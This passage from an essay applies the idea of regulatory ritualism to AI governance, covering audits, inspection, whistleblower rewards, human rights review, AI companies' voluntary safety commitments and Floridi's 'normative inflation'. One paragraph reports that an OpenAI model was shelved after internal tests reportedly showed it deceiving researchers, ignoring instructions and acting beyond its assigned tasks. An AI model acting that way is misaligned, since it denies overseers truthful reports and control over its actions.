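Here *e* is how much the vendor cuts the probability of harm, *F* is the penalty, and *k* reflects the cost of cutting harm. The probability *p* is the chance that the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring produce evidence, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits. The vendor does more to prevent harm when it is more likely to get caught. But being easy to audit raises *p*, so the vendor makes itself only as easy to audit as customers insist. Customers who cannot easily switch vendors have less use for evidence, so they monitor less, and *p* falls further.

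Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible minimum but reduces harm by less than would be best for society. In their example, the probability of harm starts at 0.6, and it would be best to remove all of it. With high switching costs, the vendor reduces it by 0.23. Much lower switching costs raise the reduction to 0.33, and adding strong independent audits raises it to the full 0.6. Setting the switching cost to zero in the same equations, without the audits, gives a reduction of only about 0.39, so in this example at least, easy switching is a poor substitute for independent audits.

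The numbers are illustrative, and the model has one vendor, no repeat dealings, and a risk that everyone knows from the start. It also assumes that the vendor acts on calculation, so it can explain strategic ritualism but not sincere ritualism. Proxy compliance is a much broader idea than ritualism. A vendor that removed 0.59 of the 0.6 would still count as proxy compliant, although it could hardly have lost all focus on the goal. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit captured by the vendor would add little to Δ.

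### Inspectors, algorithms and whistleblowers

John and Valerie Braithwaite have both written directly about automation, but they are more concerned with regulators that use it than with companies that claim to be ethical. In 2024 John Braithwaite warned that agencies were moving staff from the field to head offices, where they audited documents and used algorithms to score risks. Agencies then spend more on measuring risks and less on removing them, which he sees as another form of ritualism. He finds strong evidence that inspections improve compliance, but little systematic evidence for desk audits or algorithmic regulation. He still thinks satellite images are essential for checking whether farmers paid to grow trees have grown them. But he fears that inspectors who rely too heavily on templates and AI will stop listening and thinking.

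One of John Braithwaite's examples is Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, which Valerie Braithwaite analysed in 2020 as a failure of government integrity. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A student might earn A$13,000 in six months of work, then have no income and claim benefits for the other six. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government demanded repayment from people who could not prove such figures wrong, and in 2019 it conceded that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful. John Braithwaite partly blames consultants who sold software as a replacement for field staff. Robodebt looks like technological ritualism, though that label is an inference from the types of ritualism described in 2007.

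He would first send inspectors back into the field and station them permanently at the biggest and riskiest workplaces. Australia has long kept resident inspectors in abattoirs that export meat, and South Korea put them in its most important banks after the Asian financial crisis. In the 1970s American regulators placed them in the 78 mines with the worst accident rates, and those rates then fell below the average. Mines chosen for an unusually bad record would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but chance alone would not normally make them safer than average.

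Field inspection would suit Local Law 144 well. An inspector who sat beside a recruiter for a morning could see how much the score counted, which no posted audit shows. Inspection would be harder at a company that develops AI, because much of the evidence is in code, training records and logs. Inspectors based in the building could do little without access to those systems and the skill to understand them, though being there might still help them meet worried employees. Braithwaite points out that insiders often tell an inspector quietly where to look, which is safer than going public.

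Braithwaite would also pay whistleblowers. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and a larger share if the government declines to act and the whistleblower sues alone. Braithwaite's own AI example is the illegal development of AI weapons, but rewards could also apply to other violations. A fine under Local Law 144 can in theory reach $547,500 a year, and a quarter of that might persuade a recruiter to report an employer that had lied about its tool. Confidentiality agreements could still be an obstacle. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. A reward of this kind also depends on someone having broken a law, so an employee who revealed that an ethics office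 had never refused a project, or that a company had ignored its own pledges on AI safety, might receive nothing.

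## Promises without enforcement: human rights and AI companies

Governments also make promises that nobody can force them to keep. Every member of the United Nations has ratified at least one of its nine core human rights treaties, but the UN has no human rights court where victims can sue a government that breaks one. Hilary Charlesworth used ritualism to explain how so many governments could accept these treaties and change so little. The treaties are a closer comparison for AI companies' voluntary commitments than nursing home regulation is, because a nursing home that ignores its inspectors can lose its licence.

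### From bath water to treaties

Charlesworth first heard about ritualism at a RegNet seminar on the nursing-home research. The managers' "performance of compliance" with rules on things like bath water temperature made her think that governments might treat treaties in much the same way, as she recalled in Völkerrechtsblog's *Law as a site of politics (Part II)* (2016).

Her chapter in the Drahos collection explains why governments ratify human rights treaties without carrying them out. Ratifying a treaty takes some paperwork, whereas carrying it out, for instance by retraining the police, is slow and expensive. Ratification can help a government attract development aid, and it lets a newly independent country show it belongs to the international community. A committee of experts reads the government's periodic reports, but a government seldom suffers for sending a perfunctory one.

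Charlesworth writes that governments adopt the language of human rights "precisely to deflect human rights scrutiny" while enjoying the reputation that comes with it. This is strategic ritualism, because the governments she describes do it deliberately. She also says that resistance can be ritualistic, whereas the nursing-home researchers likened resistance to rebellion. She seems to mean governments that accept the treaty system as legitimate but refuse particular obligations under it.

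Several studies she cites found little correlation between ratifying treaties and respecting rights, and in some, violations increased after ratification. Others found improvements in democracies but not necessarily elsewhere. These results are consistent with ritualism but do not prove it. A government may sincerely want to stop torture but have little control over its prisons, and closer attention after ratification may bring more abuses to light.

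### The Universal Periodic Review

Charlesworth's main example is the Universal Periodic Review, which the UN created in 2006 to examine the human rights record of every member state, whichever treaties it has ratified. Each review takes several steps, which she and her colleague Emma Larking outlined in 2015 in Allegra Lab's *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book*:

1. The government writes a report on human rights in its country, ideally after consulting campaigners and other citizens.
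2. The UN human rights office compiles what treaty committees and independent UN experts have already found, and summarises what outside groups have sent in.
3. The government presents its report at a public session in Geneva, where other governments question it and make recommendations.
4. The government announces which recommendations it supports, and the UN Human Rights Council notes the others.
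5. The full council adopts a report on the review, after campaign groups have had a chance to comment.
6. The government is responsible for carrying out the recommendations it supported, and reports on its progress at the next review, about four and a half years later.

A government can take part politely in every step and still do nothing, because it chooses its own obligations in the fourth step and faces little risk of a penalty for neglecting them. Charlesworth notes that some governments, at their second review, interpreted the recommendations from the first very narrowly. In her view, the process works fairly well as the base of a regulatory pyramid, where governments encourage one another, but there is hardly anything above it.

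For years even reluctant governments took part in the UN's human rights review. Israel once failed to appear, according to Al Jazeera's *United States skips UN review of its human rights record*, but Charlesworth and Larking could still say in 2015 that no country had refused. The United States then missed its review in November 2025 and again in November 2026. CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human* (2026) reported that a State Department spokesperson called the UN Human Rights Council an "irredeemable body". This is open rejection rather than ritualism, and the council had no strong response available. It postponed the review until January 2027, according to Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026).

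### When rituals work

A ritual, unlike ritualism, is a formal, repeated performance that expresses shared values and can strengthen them. Couples at a wedding, for example, probably take their promises more seriously because they make them in front of guests. Charlesworth thinks the rituals of the Universal Periodic Review can similarly put pressure even on governments that approach it ritualistically.

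When an interviewer asked whether ritualism was a form of failure, Charlesworth and Larking replied that it was "not necessarily exactly the same thing". A government that must regularly account for itself in public may change its behaviour, even if it signed up for bad reasons. Some evidence supports this. Governments often announce new human rights measures shortly before their review, and their diplomats in Geneva become more willing to talk to campaigners. Officials who take part may also start wanting credit for results.

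That answer is plausible, but most of this evidence concerns how governments behave around the time of the review, not how their police behave afterwards. Any measure that a government announces just before its review is also a promise.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a less hopeful case. Davies (2021), in *How regional organizations respond to human rights*, sorts regional bodies into those that oppose human rights, treat them ritualistically, support them or embrace them, and places ASEAN in the ritualistic group. Its members set up a human rights commission in 2009 and later adopted a declaration, but they never agreed on the moral worth of human rights. They were under pressure to create such institutions but wanted to keep their tradition of not interfering in each other's affairs. Even the more democratic members were reluctant to accept strong regional oversight.

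Davies concludes that ASEAN's ritualism gives human rights legitimacy but also makes violating them seem normal. He does not think everyone involved is insincere, however. Some members of the commission have used it to push for higher standards than their governments wanted, even though governments created it largely for show.

### Promising big and delivering small

Governments can behave this way without a treaty. In 2024 John Braithwaite described leaders who promise generously at an international summit and deliver little. When a disaster is in the news, voters want their country to look caring, and no leader wants to seem stingy beside the others. A year later voters have lost interest, and spending the money at home wins more support. Leaders can also add exceptions at later summits or set deadlines that their successors will have to meet.

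His main example is a donor conference for Syria in London in February 2016. The British prime minister, David Cameron, announced pledges of $10 billion, and leaders promised to get Syrian refugee children into school. By October, donors had delivered only a fraction of what they had promised, and 370,000 Syrian refugee girls in Turkey still had no schooling. In a campaign called #YouPromised, the charity Theirworld kept publishing the shortfall and released a film in which the children told their own stories. By March 2019, European Union countries and institutions had transferred 56% more than they originally pledged.

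Braithwaite admits that this ending is unusual. Five years after their 2005 summit at Gleneagles, the G7 countries had delivered only 61% of the extra aid they had promised to sub-Saharan Africa. It is hard to know how much of the European money the campaign secured, and sending money does not guarantee that children attend school. But if leaders break promises because people forget them, it makes sense to keep reminding people. Braithwaite therefore wants international institutions to track pledges systematically. He thinks they need not punish every broken promise, as long as someone records it, demands that the leader keep it, and imposes consequences if the leader ignores the demand.

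### What AI companies promised

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, which is known as red-teaming
- share information about risks
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
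- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

In May 2024, 16 companies, several from outside the United States, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level.

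Charlesworth and Braithwaite were writing about governments, so applying their accounts to these companies is an inference, but the resemblance is close. Signing was easy and public, and it brought the companies immediate credit, while most of the burden would come later. The White House commitments even lacked an equivalent of the Universal Periodic Review, because nobody arranged for the companies to report on all eight and answer questions.

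In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each company met each indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

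The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one part and 22.9% in another, only because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in the other.

### What a low score shows

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is easiest to defend for model weights, since describing security measures in detail may help attackers. But at least one company had published evidence on each weight-security indicator, so total silence was probably unnecessary.

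Vague wording is another explanation. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children without saying what would count as protection. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements, partly because of such wording. Vagueness can also raise scores. Meta got the point for children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

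Some companies also passed or failed for reasons unrelated to effort. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies did not make models that produce either. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that had only caught up with its rivals could argue that the commitments did not apply to it.

The scores for information sharing look most like ritualism. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but Wang and colleagues could credit only seven with belonging to one that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. If the other companies thought membership was enough, they were engaging in ritualism. However, Wang and colleagues do not use the term, and they could not see what companies told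 each other in private.

These scores measure published evidence, not how much harm the companies prevented, so Burnat and Davidson are too confident in interpreting them as the widespread partial compliance that their economic model predicts. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

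One round of scoring cannot separate ritualists from companies that are trying, but repeated scoring might, by showing which companies fix their gaps. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and suggest that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for publishing a page that matches each promise to what the company has done, but note that the page does not prove Anthropic has kept its promises.

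### Withdrawn promises and a cancelled release

Some companies have openly withdrawn promises. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

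Both decisions, like the closure of an ethics office, were open withdrawals rather than ritualism. Withdrawing openly is more honest than quietly neglecting a promise while keeping the credit for it, and it lets customers, employees and governments react. But it may not protect the public any better. Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made its commitment, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead. Anthropic's argument may still be correct. If so, the original promise was a mistake, and only an agreement among developers or a law could achieve what it was meant to.

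Companies' safety procedures sometimes stop them from releasing a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. The tests changed an important decision, so in this case they were not an empty ritual.

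OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is good evidence that not every company safety test is a sham, but it doesn't show that such tests would stop a more profitable model. An assistant that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The delay was short too, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also set the standard itself and judged whether the model had met it. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a model that customers would love but that failed a test for danger to other people.

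### Whether more promises mean less

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Floridi argues that there are now so many declarations about AI that new ones weaken the rest. He compares this to inflation. If a central bank issues more money while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, if institutions issue more principles without more enforcement, each principle counts for less. In Aesop's fable, villagers ignore the boy who cried wolf because his earlier alarms were false. Floridi thinks that the dangers of AI are real but that people have learned to expect no action after each alarm. Companies and governments keep signing because signing is easy and refusing looks bad, and they change as little as they can.

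Floridi compares AI declarations with human rights treaties that governments ratify for the sake of appearances, though he does not call this ritualism. He fears that declarations also do harm, because they reassure the public and take up time that campaigners might otherwise spend pressing for laws.

He does not object to all non-binding rules. Some prepare the way for law, as early data-protection guidelines did in Europe, while others take its place. He suggests four signs that a declaration is preparing the way for law: a review or expiry date, a timetable for binding rules, specific duties for named parties, and some monitoring or reporting. He finds that the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi substitute for law.

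The White House commitments would do somewhat better on Floridi's test, though he does not apply it to them. They covered named companies and included some public reporting, and the companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. However, nobody set a date for those regulations, and Floridi warns that even a declaration with all four signs can have no effect.

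His argument that the number of declarations itself does harm is weaker. He relies on research into false alarms and on the technology industry's record of self-regulation, which he knows well from his involvement in several failed efforts, including Google's short-lived ethics council. But he does not measure whether companies take a tenth declaration less seriously than the first. Repetition can also strengthen a promise. Davies notes that in the Americas, freedom of expression began as one short clause in a declaration, grew into a detailed paragraph in a binding convention, and now has its own declaration. That region has a human rights court, so its governments had more reason to take each new text seriously.

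Broken promises therefore seem a bigger problem than the number of promises made, and Braithwaite's pledge tracking would address them. For example, an AI summit could begin with each company explaining in public what it had done about the promises it made at the last summit.
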